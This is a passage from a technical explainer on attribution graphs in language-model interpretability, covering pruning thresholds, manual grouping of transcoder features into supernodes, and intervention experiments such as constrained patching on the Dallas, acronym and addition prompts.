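| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Lowering the pruning threshold from 0.95 to 0.9 removes 99 nodes and reduces completeness by only 0.04. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0.7 removes just 28 nodes but reduces completeness by 0.12, about ten times as much per node. The default lies between these two steps and leaves a graph small enough to read node by node, but 30% of the influence-weighted input to the displayed nodes comes from sources the user cannot see or interpret.

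This example covers one prompt, and other graphs are larger. More generally, the same researchers found they could cut the number of nodes tenfold while reducing completeness by 20%.

### Thresholds in practice

Ameisen and colleagues use pruning thresholds of 0.8 for nodes and 0.98 for edges. They call the choice arbitrary and say they set the values by hand to preserve important paths while making the graph small enough to interpret. Many others use the same or similar values. The library by Hanna and colleagues has 0.8 and 0.98 as its command-line defaults, although the example in their paper uses 0.95 for edges. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) also uses 0.8 and 0.95.

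Researchers who work with Gemma-2 (2B) have varied the settings more. Birardi and Paulo generate graphs with an edge threshold of 0.85 and then filter the nodes again, leaving 200 to 700 features for their batch experiments. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, lower the node threshold instead, to 0.7 in one experiment and 0.4 in two others. The shared link to Hanna and colleagues' Dallas graph uses 0.6.

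| Source | Transcoders | Node threshold | Edge threshold | Size of the pruned graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | CLT | 0.8 | 0.98 | 55 nodes (acronym prompt) |
| Hanna and Ameisen | PLTs | 0.8 | 0.98 | Not given |
| *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* | CLT | 0.8 | 0.95 | Not given |
| Birardi and Paulo | CLT | 0.8 | 0.85 | 600 to 5,000 nodes |
| Patel and colleagues | PLTs | 0.7 | Default | About 585 features |
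| Patel and colleagues | PLTs | 0.4 | Default | 40 to 80 features |

The same threshold gives graphs of very different sizes. At 0.7, the acronym graph has 27 nodes, while the Gemma graphs of Patel and colleagues have around 585 features. The type of transcoder does not explain all of the difference, because Birardi and Paulo also use a CLT and their graphs still have at least 600 nodes at 0.8.

This is partly because the threshold fixes a share of influence rather than a number of nodes. A handful of nodes will reach 80% if they hold most of the influence, but it takes hundreds if many features each hold a little. A transcoder that activates more features per token tends to spread influence more thinly. Longer prompts also increase the count because, as Hanna and colleagues point out, the number of active features grows in proportion to prompt length.

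Repeated features also enlarge the graph. Suppose the transcoder in the worked example had split F3 into two features, one feeding the other, as PLTs often do when a concept persists over several layers. Each would have an influence of 0.60, the total would rise from 2.5 to 3.1, and the program would need five nodes instead of four to reach 80%, even though the computation would be the same. On an analogy prompt about capitals, Ameisen and colleagues measured an average path length of 2.3 edges with a CLT and 3.7 with PLTs.

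Errors can have the opposite effect and make the graph smaller. An error node has no inputs, so every path traced back to it ends there. If a transcoder reproduces the model badly, a few large error nodes may account for much of the influence, so the program needs fewer features to reach the threshold. A small graph can therefore mean that the computation is simple or that the transcoder missed most of it. The completeness and replacement scores help distinguish these cases, so they are more useful than the threshold for comparing graphs from different models.

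Denser graphs also cost more to interpret. Patel and colleagues used a language model to group features and paid about 60 cents per graph at a threshold of 0.7, compared with about 5 cents at the stricter threshold of 0.4. On the Dallas prompt, the 0.4 threshold left 42 features. Birardi and Paulo used a different transcoder and a looser setting, and had 1,182 features for the same prompt and model.

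### Graphs that are never complete

For long prompts, some selection takes place before pruning starts. The program needs one backward pass for every node whose incoming edges it calculates, so the cost rises with the number of active features. Ameisen and colleagues therefore sometimes build the graph adaptively:

1. Calculate the edges into the output nodes.
2. Estimate the influence of every node found so far, and treat nodes whose own inputs are still unknown as errors.
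3. Calculate the edges into the most influential of these unexplored nodes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the graph has reached a set number of explored nodes.

The library by Hanna and colleagues stops at 7,500 feature nodes by default, and Birardi and Paulo set a limit of 5,000 for the graphs they generate through Neuronpedia. Hanna and Ameisen recalculate influence at intervals while the graph grows. Their runs took from a few seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model to a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter model.

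Short prompts rarely reach the limit, but at the Claude 3.5 Haiku rate of 235 active features per token, a 64-token prompt would have about 15,000 feature nodes. A program with a limit of 7,500 would trace the inputs of only about half of them. The estimates omit any path through an untraced feature, so a node that matters mainly through such paths looks less important than it is. Users cannot recover these connections by relaxing the pruning threshold afterwards, because the program never calculated them.

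### Does influence find the nodes that matter?

Influence is calculated from the graph, so a feature with a high score may not matter to the model itself. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on 20 prompts by switching off every feature in turn and measuring how much the model's output probabilities changed. They measured the change with KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and compared it with three possible predictors: the feature's influence, the weight of its direct edge to the output, and its activation.

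Influence had the highest average correlation with the effect of switching a feature off, followed by the direct edge and then activation. This supports counting indirect paths, and it means a user who looked for the most active features would choose worse than one who went by influence.

However, the experiment switched off one feature at a time, whereas pruning discards hundreds of nodes together. Many small effects can add up, and the experiment does not show how the model would behave without all the discarded features. Influence also excludes a feature's effect on where the model attends. In another acronym graph, for "National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" has very little influence on the answer "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues suspect it contributes mainly by changing attention patterns, which the graph treats as fixed.

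Strict pruning can still preserve the main step of a simple computation. Patel and colleagues pruned graphs at 0.4 for 100 questions like the Dallas one, where the model must identify a state or country before naming its capital. In 99 of the graphs, at least one feature for that intermediate place survived. These questions are an easy case because each has a single, well-known intermediate step.

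Hanna and Ameisen's study of planning is a harder case. They gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which require "an" because the next word will be "accountant". Features for the planned word carried only a modest share of the influence between the prompt and the output. The researchers think much of the rest passes through features that promote both "a" and "an". Yet on prompts that a model had answered correctly, switching off the planning features lowered the probability of the right article when that article was "an".

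A feature that makes the model favor one answer over another can rank below features that support both, so a strict threshold would remove it first. A user who wants to know why the model preferred one token to another can have circuit-tracer trace the graph from the difference between the two tokens' logits. A feature that promotes both tokens equally then has no direct edge to the target, so features that favor one token over the other rank higher.

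## How are features grouped into supernodes by hand?

A pruned graph still contains dozens or hundreds of features, while a finished diagram has only a handful of boxes. Working by hand, a person labels the features, then combines those that play the same role on the prompt into supernodes. Ameisen and colleagues concede that grouping is "inherently somewhat subjective", but consider it necessary because a single feature often accounts for only part of a step in the computation.

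### Labelling the features

How hard a feature is to label depends largely on its layer. Many features in the early layers are input features, which activate on one token or on closely related tokens. The highlighted words on the feature card are usually enough to label an input feature. For example, if nearly every highlighted word is "digital", the feature can be labeled "digital".

Many late-layer features are output features, which promote one next token or several closely related ones. Ameisen and colleagues label these "say X". The list of promoted tokens is the best evidence for such a label, because a "say X" feature activates on whatever word comes just before X. The list is also more informative in late layers than in early ones, because fewer remaining steps can change the feature's effect. In labels for acronym prompts, an underscore stands for any letter, so a "say DA_" feature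 promotes acronyms that start with "DA".

Features in the middle layers tend to be more abstract and take more work to label. The researchers may use the passages on which a feature is active, the tokens it promotes and suppresses, and its neighbours in the graph. Using the neighbours risks circular reasoning. Suppose a person labels an unclear feature "Texas" because it receives input from "Dallas" and feeds "Austin". The path from Dallas through Texas to Austin then follows partly from the label, so it is weaker evidence that the model identified the state.

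Addition is an unusually favourable case. For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Ameisen and colleagues could plot each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, with the first number on one axis and the second on the other. A feature that responds to the size of the sum produces a diagonal band, and one that responds to the last digits produces a regular pattern of dots. The plot describes the feature completely for these problems. No such list of all possible inputs exists for "Texas" or "harmful request". Even for addition, the researchers mislabelled some features when they had only the usual text passages.

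Lindsey and colleagues describe their short labels as very rough and missing considerable detail, but Ameisen and colleagues found that imperfect labels still revealed much of a graph's structure. A label or supernode only has to capture the part of a feature's behaviour that matters on the prompt.

### Choosing what belongs together

The 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features are active on the word "Digital" in this prompt. Each responds to the word in different contexts or with different capitalisation, but only its first letter, "D", matters for the acronym. All three features have positive edges to the same later nodes. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat them as one unit.

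They name several kinds of similarity that can justify a group:

- The features are active in similar contexts.
- They have similar links to input tokens or promote similar output tokens.
- They have similar incoming or outgoing edges on the prompt.

Which of these matters depends on the claim the researchers want to make about the mechanism. They also generally prefer supernodes whose members promote each other and have effects of the same sign on later nodes.

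The preference for matching signs prevents misleading edges. For example, one feature on "Dallas" might add 3 to the input of a "say Austin" feature while another subtracts 2. If a person groups them and sums their effects, the group contributes only 1 and looks unimportant. Summing absolute values instead gives 5, which hides the fact that the features oppose each other. Arora and colleagues often found units in their neuron graphs that had similar inputs but opposing effects on the output.

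Mutual promotion cannot hold for every pair of features, because edges run only from lower to higher layers and so never connect two features in the same layer. The three "Digital" features could all be in one layer and still make a sensible group.

The prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" led to a much more mixed supernode. The 18-layer model answers "basketball" with 65% confidence, and the diagram shows two main paths to that answer. One starts at "plays" and "sport" and promotes sports in general. The other starts at the player's name and promotes basketball in particular, while counting against football. For the start of the second path, Ameisen and colleagues put all of the following into one group:

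- features sensitive to the name "Michael"
- a feature in layer 1 that already recognises the pair "Michael Jordan"
- features for other celebrities
- features that respond both to Michael Jordan and to unrelated things, including the one that is more active on "synergy"

These features all help to represent the player on this prompt, though they would not look alike to someone who read only their cards. Their shared role is enough to support the claim that information about Jordan leads to basketball. The group would be useless for explaining how the model recognises the name, because it combines features for the first name alone with one that represents the already recognised full name.

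Ameisen and colleagues used smaller groups in the addition graph because they claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku works out the last digit and the approximate size of the sum along parallel paths, which it combines near the end. Some of the features active on "36" represent its last digit, some the number itself, and some its approximate size. Grouping them by context would put them all together, like the "Digital" features. That single group would feed both paths, and the graph would no longer show which features contribute to which path.

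This flexibility probably also explains why early attempts at automation failed. Ameisen and colleagues tried several clustering methods, including one based on the features' output vectors and one based on their edges, but none could produce the full range of groups that their claims required. A standard clustering program applies one measure of similarity throughout, whereas the researchers grouped features by context in one graph and by function in another.

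Later work has tried to make the criteria explicit. Arora and colleagues note that nobody had established what makes a good supernode, since all earlier grouping was manual. Patel and colleagues instructed a language model, among other things, to keep "say X" features separate from features for X itself and to leave weakly related features ungrouped.

Without such rules, grouping involves much trial and error. The LessWrong forum post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes the usual routine, in which a researcher inspects many examples for each feature, groups features by intuition, and keeps revising the groups. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before measuring the results of any intervention, so a bad result could not lead them to move a feature to another group. Before then, they could still revise the groups until the graph looked sensible,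 and they had already influenced its contents by tagging key nodes so that these would survive an extra round of pruning.

The original papers also include no score for the quality of the groups. Ameisen and colleagues say the coherence of their supernodes deserves evaluation, but they did not try to measure it and left that judgment to readers.

### The Dallas graph, layer by layer

The shared address of the Dallas graph for Gemma-2 (2B) allows this kind of check. Of the 26 nodes that Hanna and colleagues pinned, 19 belong to a group, and their identifiers show how each group is spread over the layers:

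| Group | Token | Layers of its members |
|---|---|---|
| capital | "capital" | 1, 3, 4, 6, 15 |
| state | "state" | 0, 6 |
| Texas | "Dallas" | 4, 7, 14, 16, 19, 20 |
| preposition followed by place name | "is" | 18, 19 |
| capital cities / say a capital city | "is" | 7, 16, 17, 21 |

Each group stays at one token position and has at most one feature per layer. Most groups span much of the model's 26-layer depth. The "Texas" box, for example, combines features from layer 4 to layer 20. The activity it represents therefore continues through most of the computation, although the single box can suggest that the model identifies the state at one moment.

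The boxes also differ from those Lindsey and colleagues drew for the same prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their diagram has separate groups for "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The Gemma graph has no group for "Dallas" or "say Austin", and the name of its last group combines a concept (capital cities) with an output (say a capital city), which Patel and colleagues' rule would put in separate groups. The difference could come from the models, the transcoders or the people who did the grouping, and the diagrams alone are not enough to tell which.

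Feature 15589 of layer 20 is harder to judge. It is in the "Texas" group at "Dallas" but ungrouped at "is", and there is a good argument for treating the two copies differently. Its activity at "Dallas" suggests that the model has identified the state, while its activity at "is" suggests that this information has reached the position where the model predicts its answer. A box containing both copies would hide the transfer. Grouping only the copy at "Dallas" also fits the experiment on this prompt, which suppressed the Texas features only at that position.

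They did not follow this principle in their Spanish graph about Michael Jordan. Its "play" group contains feature 15208 of layer 15 at two token positions, so the diagram does not show any transfer between those tokens. Both choices are defensible, but a reader comparing the two diagrams has to know that a box can cover one position in the first and two in the second.

The link probably opens a graph made with different transcoders from those described in the text. Hanna and colleagues say they used their CLT with 2.5 million features for this example, which has about 96,000 features per layer. However, all 22 feature nodes in the link's address have numbers below 16,384. This would be very unlikely with the large CLT, but is expected with 16,384 features per layer, as in the smaller CLT with 426,000 features in total. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to check which transcoders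 the graph uses first, because the same number refers to an unrelated feature in another transcoder.

### Edges between supernodes

Once a person has formed the groups, a program can calculate the edges between them. The formula that Ameisen and colleagues give for the edge from a source group $S$ to a target group $T$ can be written in two steps:

$$r_j = \sum_{i \in S} w_{ij}, \qquad E_{S \to T} = \frac{\sum_{j \in T} f_j\, r_j}{\sum_{j \in T} f_j}$$

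Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the edge from a single source node $i$ to a single target node $j$, and $r_j$ is the sum of these weights for node $j$. Ameisen and colleagues mark the weights with a prime, which suggests that they are rescaled as in pruning, so that each is a share of the target node's input. They write $f_j$ as "frac_external", which presumably means the fraction of a node's input that comes from outside its own supernode.

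The formula first adds up everything that a target node receives from the source group. It then averages these sums over the target group, with more weight for nodes that depend mainly on outside input. Suppose that a target group has two nodes with external fractions of 0.9 and 0.5, which receive 0.5 and 0.2 of their input from the source group:

$$E_{S \to T} = \frac{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.2}{0.9 + 0.5} = \frac{0.55}{1.4} \approx 0.39$$

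A plain average would be 0.35. The weighted result is higher because the first node, which receives more from the source group, also depends more on input from outside its own group.

The difference is much larger when the features in a group form a chain. In a target group of three features, for example, the first might receive 0.6 of its input from a "Dallas" group and none from its own group, while the other two each receive 0.02 from "Dallas" and 0.9 from their own group. The plain average is (0.6 + 0.02 + 0.02) / 3 = 0.21, which makes the connection look weak only because two more features repeat what the first one detected. The formula weights the features by their external fractions of 1, 0.1 and 0.1, which gives (0.6 + 0.002 + 0.002) / 1.2 = 0.50.

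Under this reading, the lowest-layer member of a group always has an external fraction of 1, because no other member can feed into it. The denominator therefore can't be zero, and the member where information enters the group always counts in full.

The formula sums over the source group and averages over the target group. If each of the three "Digital" features supplied 0.1 of the input to a later node, the group would supply 0.3. The main benefit of grouping is that weak edges like these can together show an important step. But a person can also strengthen an outgoing edge by adding features to the source group, as long as their effects have the same sign. Group sizes vary even within one diagram. In the "DAG" graph, "say _A" contains one feature and "say D_" contains six.

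Grouping can create loops, which a graph of single features never has. In the Dallas graph, the "preposition" group has features in layers 18 and 19 at the token "is". The "capital cities" group has features at the same token in layers 7, 16, 17 and 21. Its first three features can feed the "preposition" group, which can then feed the feature in layer 21. Each group may therefore appear to cause the other, although every edge between features runs forwards through the model. To find the order of events, a user has to look at the individual features again.

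### Why so many features are similar

Grouping would hardly be necessary if each concept had one feature. Ameisen and colleagues discuss several reasons why it does not.

Feature splitting occurs when the transcoder learns many narrow features where a person would expect a single general one. To test for it, the researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during". A true "say 'during'" feature would be active on all twelve. They found no such feature, only features that were active on some of the prompts.

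The narrow features may each have a real meaning. For example, one could represent "during" before a historical period and another "during" before an event. In that case the transcoder has found distinctions that exist in the model, and whether to group the features depends on the question. Someone who wants to know why the model said "during" doesn't need that much detail and will group them, but someone studying how the model distinguishes periods from events should keep them separate.

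A larger transcoder does not solve the problem. Ameisen and colleagues found that the "during" features became less general as the CLT grew, so researchers who use a larger one have more grouping to do. A smaller CLT might provide broader features, but it would capture less of the model's computation and leave larger errors.

Splitting can also leave gaps in the general features, which is called feature absorption. A transcoder might learn separate features for New York and Los Angeles, along with a "U.S. cities" feature that is active for every U.S. city except those two. A person who built a "U.S. city" supernode from a prompt about Chicago could not reuse it on a prompt about New York, because the general feature would be inactive.

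Besides creating surplus nodes, splitting can keep the auxiliary model from finding the direction that matters for the computation. *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders*, another LessWrong post, reports such cases. Grouping the features that a transcoder did find cannot be relied on to restore one that it missed.

Features also repeat because of the model's depth. In many transformers, the residual stream grows from layer to layer because each layer adds new information at a larger scale. Older information becomes relatively faint unless later layers amplify it. This amplification helps explain the strings of similar features in PLT graphs.

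Ameisen and colleagues show the effect with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which asks for Denmark. Their PLT graph contains a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT graph replaces these with features in layer 1. The six "Texas" features in six layers of the Gemma graph may be a similar chain.

Merging such a chain loses information, whether a CLT does it in training or a person does it afterwards. The PLT graph also shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which features for the city and the country reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT graph shows none of this exchange. If the original model works this way, the CLT graph misrepresents the mechanism. A person who groups the PLT features into a "Copenhagen" box and a "Denmark" box also loses the sequence, but can recover it by opening the groups.

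Ameisen and colleagues regard manual grouping as an ad hoc workaround. They expect a proper solution to need features at several levels of generality, so that "say 'during'" could exist alongside its narrower variants. They point to Matryoshka sparse autoencoders, which learn nested sets of features from broad to narrow, and to meta-SAEs, which find common components in features that another autoencoder has learned. With either method, a researcher would choose a level of detail instead of grouping features by hand for each prompt.

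### What a group hides

A supernode's name describes what its members have in common, so it hides how they differ. This matters little in the "Digital" group, where the differences concern capitalisation and context. In other graphs the differences may be part of the mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that broad labels such as "unknown entity", "harmful request" and "notions of largeness" combine features with specialised roles at different depths of the model.

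This suspicion comes from their work on addition. Plots showed exactly what each feature did there, which let them distinguish features that read the numbers, looked up combinations of digits and represented properties of the sum. Without the plots, someone might well have put many of these features into one group called "addition". No comparable plot exists for requests that a model refuses, so researchers cannot easily tell whether a "harmful request" group performs one step or several.

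Grouping also makes it hard to compare circuits across prompts. In the "during" test, two of the twelve prompts could each have a supernode called "say 'during'" with no features in common. The two circuits would then appear unrelated to a researcher comparing feature numbers but identical to one comparing labels, even though the model might have reached the word in different ways.

Published comparisons of graphs tend to match supernodes by their labels and roles. Lindsey and colleagues replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the Dallas question and made a second graph, in which "Oakland", "California" and "say Sacramento" took the places of "Dallas", "Texas" and "say Austin". The correspondence is convincing because the question has a clear structure, and because activating the California features on the Dallas prompt changed the answer to "Sacramento". But the researchers decided which supernodes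 corresponded after labelling and grouping both graphs themselves.

Grouping features by hand gets harder as the number of prompts grows. To show that a model answers all questions about state capitals in the same way, a researcher would have to group the features in every graph by the same standard. Ameisen and colleagues say it is hard to study how far a mechanism generalises because the active features change from prompt to prompt. Hanna and colleagues say that combining circuits from many prompts into one account of a task is an unsolved problem, and suggest that solving it may require faster ways to label features and form supernodes.

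## Do interventions confirm the grouped explanation?

A supernode diagram summarises a graph of the local replacement model. To test whether the original model works the same way, researchers change a supernode's features while the original model runs, then compare the effects with the graph's predictions. In the published case studies, the results mostly agree with the diagrams in broad outline. However, the researchers choose where and how strongly to intervene, and the graphs predict details much less accurately.

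### Why a graph is only a hypothesis

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the error nodes make up for whatever the transcoders miss. The local replacement model can therefore match the original model's output while its features work by a different mechanism.

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) describes a small model that takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each. It uses two neurons per number, one for positive values and one for negative values. A transcoder trained on varied data learned the same rule. When a list starting 1, 1, 1 and continuing with zeros made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned an extra feature for that exact list, because training rewards it for using few features and this one replaces three. The original model has no such feature and handles each number separately.

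Both mechanisms return the same answer on the repeated list, but they differ when the input changes. If the first number falls from 1 to 0.5, the original model returns 0.5, 1, 1. A feature for the whole list would weaken and lower all three outputs, for example to 0.5, 0.5, 0.5.

Olah calls the work very preliminary and notes that a transcoder can diverge only so far from the model, because it has to reproduce the model's activity one step at a time. In the toy model, the false feature disappeared when the transcoder was penalized for responding to small input changes differently from the original.

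A CLT can also misrepresent the number of steps in a computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that, in a small logical model with a known mechanism, CLTs can replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step paths. Suppressing an early feature would not reveal this error, because the answer would change whether the model used one step or two. A researcher would also have to test the intermediate step.

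*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares the replacement model to a model organism, which biologists study in place of the organism they want to understand. Interventions help because the researcher changes the transcoder's features but measures the effect on the original model's output.

### Constrained patching

Researchers describe the strength of an intervention by its steering factor. A factor of 1 leaves a feature unchanged, 0 switches it off, and −1 reverses its contribution. A CLT feature writes to many layers, so they also have to choose a range of layers in which to change its output. Ameisen and colleagues use a method called constrained patching:

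1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs, attention patterns and feature activations.
2. Choose the features, the steering factor and the range of layers.
3. For each layer in the range, calculate a new MLP output in which only the chosen features' contributions differ.
4. Run the model with the MLP outputs in that range fixed at the new values and the attention patterns fixed at the recorded ones.
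5. Let the MLPs after the range compute as usual, and measure the changes in later features and in the output.

The calculation in step 3 can be written as

$$\tilde{y}^{\,\ell} = y^{\ell} + \sum_{s} (M_s - 1)\, a_s\, d_s^{\,\ell}$$

where $y^{\ell}$ is the recorded MLP output at layer $\ell$, $M_s$ is the steering factor of feature $s$, $a_s$ is its recorded activation, and $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is its output vector for that layer. A factor of −1 therefore subtracts twice the feature's original contribution, and a factor of −5 subtracts six times as much. If a feature is inactive on the prompt, multiplying its activation has no effect, so researchers set it to a value based on another prompt where it is active.

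A simpler method would add or subtract the feature's output vector at each layer as the model runs, but this can count the same effect twice. Suppose a feature writes 2 units to the MLP output at layer 2 and 2 units at layer 3, and the original model produces the second amount only because layer 3 reads the first. Subtracting 2 at layer 2 already reduces layer 3's output from 2 to 0. Subtracting another 2 at layer 3 brings its output to −2, when switching the feature off should leave it at 0. Constrained patching avoids this by calculating both new outputs in advance and setting each to 0.

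### Iterative patching

Constrained patching blocks knock-on effects inside the patched range. If a change at layer 1 would alter a feature at layer 3, and the range runs to layer 5, the altered feature can't affect the fixed MLP outputs at layers 4 and 5.

Iterative patching includes these effects. After each change, the program recalculates the features that read from the patched layers and uses their new activations to compute the following layers. At the end of the range, it puts the resulting residual stream back into the original model. Iterative patching also avoids double counting, because the transcoder's features supply the MLP outputs in the range instead of adding to outputs that the model has already recomputed.

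Each round of recalculation in iterative patching adds transcoder error, which can build up. Inside the range, the method also relies on the replacement model, whose accuracy is being tested. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prefer constrained patching for checking a graph. The library by Hanna and colleagues uses iterative patching by default and offers constrained patching as an option, so two people testing the same supernode may get different results unless they use the same setting.

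The results of constrained patching also depend heavily on the last layer of the range. A range that ends too early leaves much of a feature's output unchanged. One that covers every layer fixes all the MLP outputs, so the experiment no longer shows how the model would respond.

The acronym graph from the previous section shows how a graph can guide this choice. Its "Analytics" features act mainly through "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG" features in layer 13 and above. Ameisen and colleagues therefore predicted that the effect of suppressing "Analytics" would level off before layer 13 and then shrink as the range extended further, because a longer range would block more of the later steps.

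### The acronym prompt

In the acronym experiment, Ameisen and colleagues set one supernode at a time to −1 times its original value. They then measured every other supernode's activation as a fraction of its original level, and the effect on the answer "DAG".

Suppressing the features for a word weakened the features for its first letter. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened the "say DA_" group. These results agree with the diagram, in which the two words contribute separate letters that the model later combines.

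Some groups had no clear effect at this strength. Setting "say _A" or "say DA_" to −1 barely changed the score of "DAG", but setting "say _A" to −5 did have an effect. The researchers explain that "say _A" contains only one feature and acts on the answer indirectly through "say DA_".

The explanation is plausible, but it makes the result weaker evidence for the "say _A" box than for the word groups. Features never have negative activations in normal runs, and a factor of −5 moves the model three times as far from its usual state as −1 does. The experiment shows that a strong intervention on "say _A" can affect the answer. The small effect at −1 suggests that this one feature does little by itself on the prompt, even though it has its own box in the diagram.

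### Adding 36 and 59

To test whether Claude 3.5 Haiku has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum, Ameisen and colleagues set supernodes to the negative of their original values.

Suppressing the features for the last digit of 6 in "36" also weakened the rest of the last-digit path, including features that combine a 6 with a 9 and features for sums ending in 5. Features for a sum of roughly 92 remained mostly intact. Suppressing the features for the approximate size of either number weakened the size path but not the last-digit path.

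The model's answers also changed. Without the "_6" features, it confidently answered 98 instead of 95, and with "_9" suppressed, it answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such number patterns. The 98 could be explained by the model adding the remaining 9 to itself, which gives 18 and so a last digit of 8, while the other path kept the sum in the nineties. But by the same reasoning, the model should have answered 92 with "_9" suppressed, because 6 plus 6 is 12.

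Both wrong answers still support the separation into two paths, because the last digit changed and the tens digit stayed at 9. But the explanation for 98 came after the result and failed on the closest comparison available. The graph helped predict which part of the answer would change, but not what the new digit would be.

Suppressing later features made the model's output less certain instead of producing one new answer. Suppressing the features that combine 6 and 9 spread the answers over a range of five numbers, and suppressing the feature for sums ending in 95 spread them over a wider range.

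In the Michael Jordan graph, the same researchers found that suppressing either the "sport" or the "Michael Jordan" group had a large effect on the score of "basketball" but comparatively little effect on the other group, as expected if the two paths run in parallel.

### From Austin to Sacramento

Lindsey and colleagues ran similar tests on the Dallas prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model answered with other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but not "Texas". Suppressing "say a capital" led the model to complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

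The researchers also replaced the "Texas" features with features for other places, taken from graphs of related prompts. With California features, the model answered "Sacramento". Replacements needed a stronger intervention when the new place was not a US state. The researchers suggest that the features for these places fit less naturally into the model's mechanism for this prompt.

Hanna and colleagues repeated the replacement in Gemma-2 (2B). At the position of "Dallas", they set the Texas features to −4 times their original activations. They also set the California features to 10 times their original value, presumably the value on the matching Oakland prompt. They used constrained patching over layers 16 to 21. The five most likely next tokens changed as follows:

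| Before | Probability | After | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 0.441 | Sacramento | 0.303 |
| not | 0.077 | San | 0.112 |
| the | 0.053 | Austin | 0.087 |
| Texas | 0.041 | not | 0.077 |
| Fort | 0.036 | the | 0.041 |

The new answer is more informative than the drop in "Austin" alone. Many large disturbances could make the model lose the right answer, but few would make it name the capital of the state the researchers had put in. The model also answered "Sacramento" rather than "California", which suggests it was still combining the state with the request for a capital.

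The rest of the output shows that the replacement was imperfect. The second most likely token was now "San", which begins the names of several large Californian cities but not the capital, so the California features may also have promoted the state's cities in general. "Austin" kept a probability of 0.087. Lindsey and colleagues report in their joint post on circuit research that a Gemma graph of the Dallas question contains shortcut paths directly from "Dallas" to "Austin", alongside the path through "Texas". Such shortcuts could explain why "Austin" remained, but this experiment does not test them separately.

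The choice of layers also limits the conclusion. Hanna and colleagues fixed the MLP outputs up to layer 21, a range late enough for all the changed features to have an effect. Gemma-2 (2B) has 26 layers, numbered from 0, so only the MLPs in layers 22 to 25 could respond freely. In their shared Dallas graph, every grouped feature is in layer 21 or below. If the graph behind the experiment has a similar layout, fixing those outputs blocked most of the effects that would run through the other groups. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the model uses a representation of the state to choose its answer, but it provides much less evidence about whether the "capital cities / say a capital city" group is the next step.

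The prompt is also inconsistent. It is "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" in the text, but "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in" in the heading of the probability chart. The joint post shows a Gemma graph for the second wording without "Fact:", so the group had worked with both versions. The probabilities may therefore come from a different prompt than the published diagram. The two wordings have the same answer, but they put "Dallas" at different positions and need separate graphs. Anyone trying to reproduce the numbers may need to test both.

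### Which results are informative

Some agreement between a graph and an intervention is almost guaranteed. If a researcher changes one feature and keeps attention patterns fixed, the next feature's input has to change by nearly the amount the edge between them indicates.

In the earlier invented example, "Texas" supplied 2.0 of the "Austin" feature's total input of 2.9. Setting "Texas" to −1 changes its contribution to −2.0, which lowers the total to −1.1 and switches the "Austin" feature off. We can calculate this from the edge weights alone, so confirming it by experiment would add almost nothing. An experiment would be useful for testing whether the original model then stops answering "Austin".

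Ameisen and colleagues describe the general case, in which feature A activates B, B activates C, and C promotes a token. Suppressing A will weaken B almost automatically, so the useful test is whether C and the token are also affected. In the acronym experiment, the drop in "say D_" after suppressing "Digital" is therefore weak evidence, while the effect on "DAG" is stronger evidence.

How much a result proves also depends on where the affected feature is:

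| Effect | Can it contradict the graph? |
|---|---|
| Direct effect on a feature inside the patched range | No, agreement follows from the method |
| Direct effect on a feature after the range | Yes, if mechanisms missing from the graph overwhelm it |
| Indirect effect on a feature after the range | Yes, if the original model does not use that path |
| Change in the model's answer | Yes |

Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in the model's answer as the most important evidence, because they are easy to interpret and do not depend on how the transcoder divides the model's activity. A missing effect can also be informative, as long as the graph predicts it and the feature comes after the patched range.

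However, the answer alone cannot confirm every box in a diagram, because many different mechanisms could make "Sacramento" more likely when California features are active. To test a particular intermediate box, a researcher must also change that box and check whether the answer responds as the diagram predicts.

### Choosing the layers and the strength

The main objection to these experiments is that the researchers chose settings that worked. Ameisen and colleagues disclose that they tried several ranges of layers for each supernode in the acronym experiment and reported the one that lowered the score of "DAG" most. They also call their steering factors "somewhat ad-hoc and empirically driven". Switching a feature off is often not enough to change the answer, so they use negative values, and they often activate added features far above their usual level.

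The largest of a dozen results will usually overstate the typical effect. A strong enough intervention will also change the answer, even if the features play only a minor role. The published effect sizes are therefore a poor guide to how much each supernode contributes when the model runs normally.

Some of this freedom has good technical reasons. Features write to different layers, so no single range suits every supernode. Constrained patching also captures only part of a feature's effect, and a stronger intervention can make up for the rest. But these reasons do not determine a particular factor. Hanna and colleagues used −4 for Texas, 10 for California and −2 for the Spanish features in their other example, without explaining the values.

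Lindsey and colleagues can partly answer this objection, because they fixed their labels and supernodes before measuring any effects. They also tried to choose their case studies before running these experiments.

These precautions protect the grouping, but not the layers or the steering factors. They also do not make the groups independent of the researchers' expectations, because the researchers had already studied the graph and knew the model's answer when they formed the groups.

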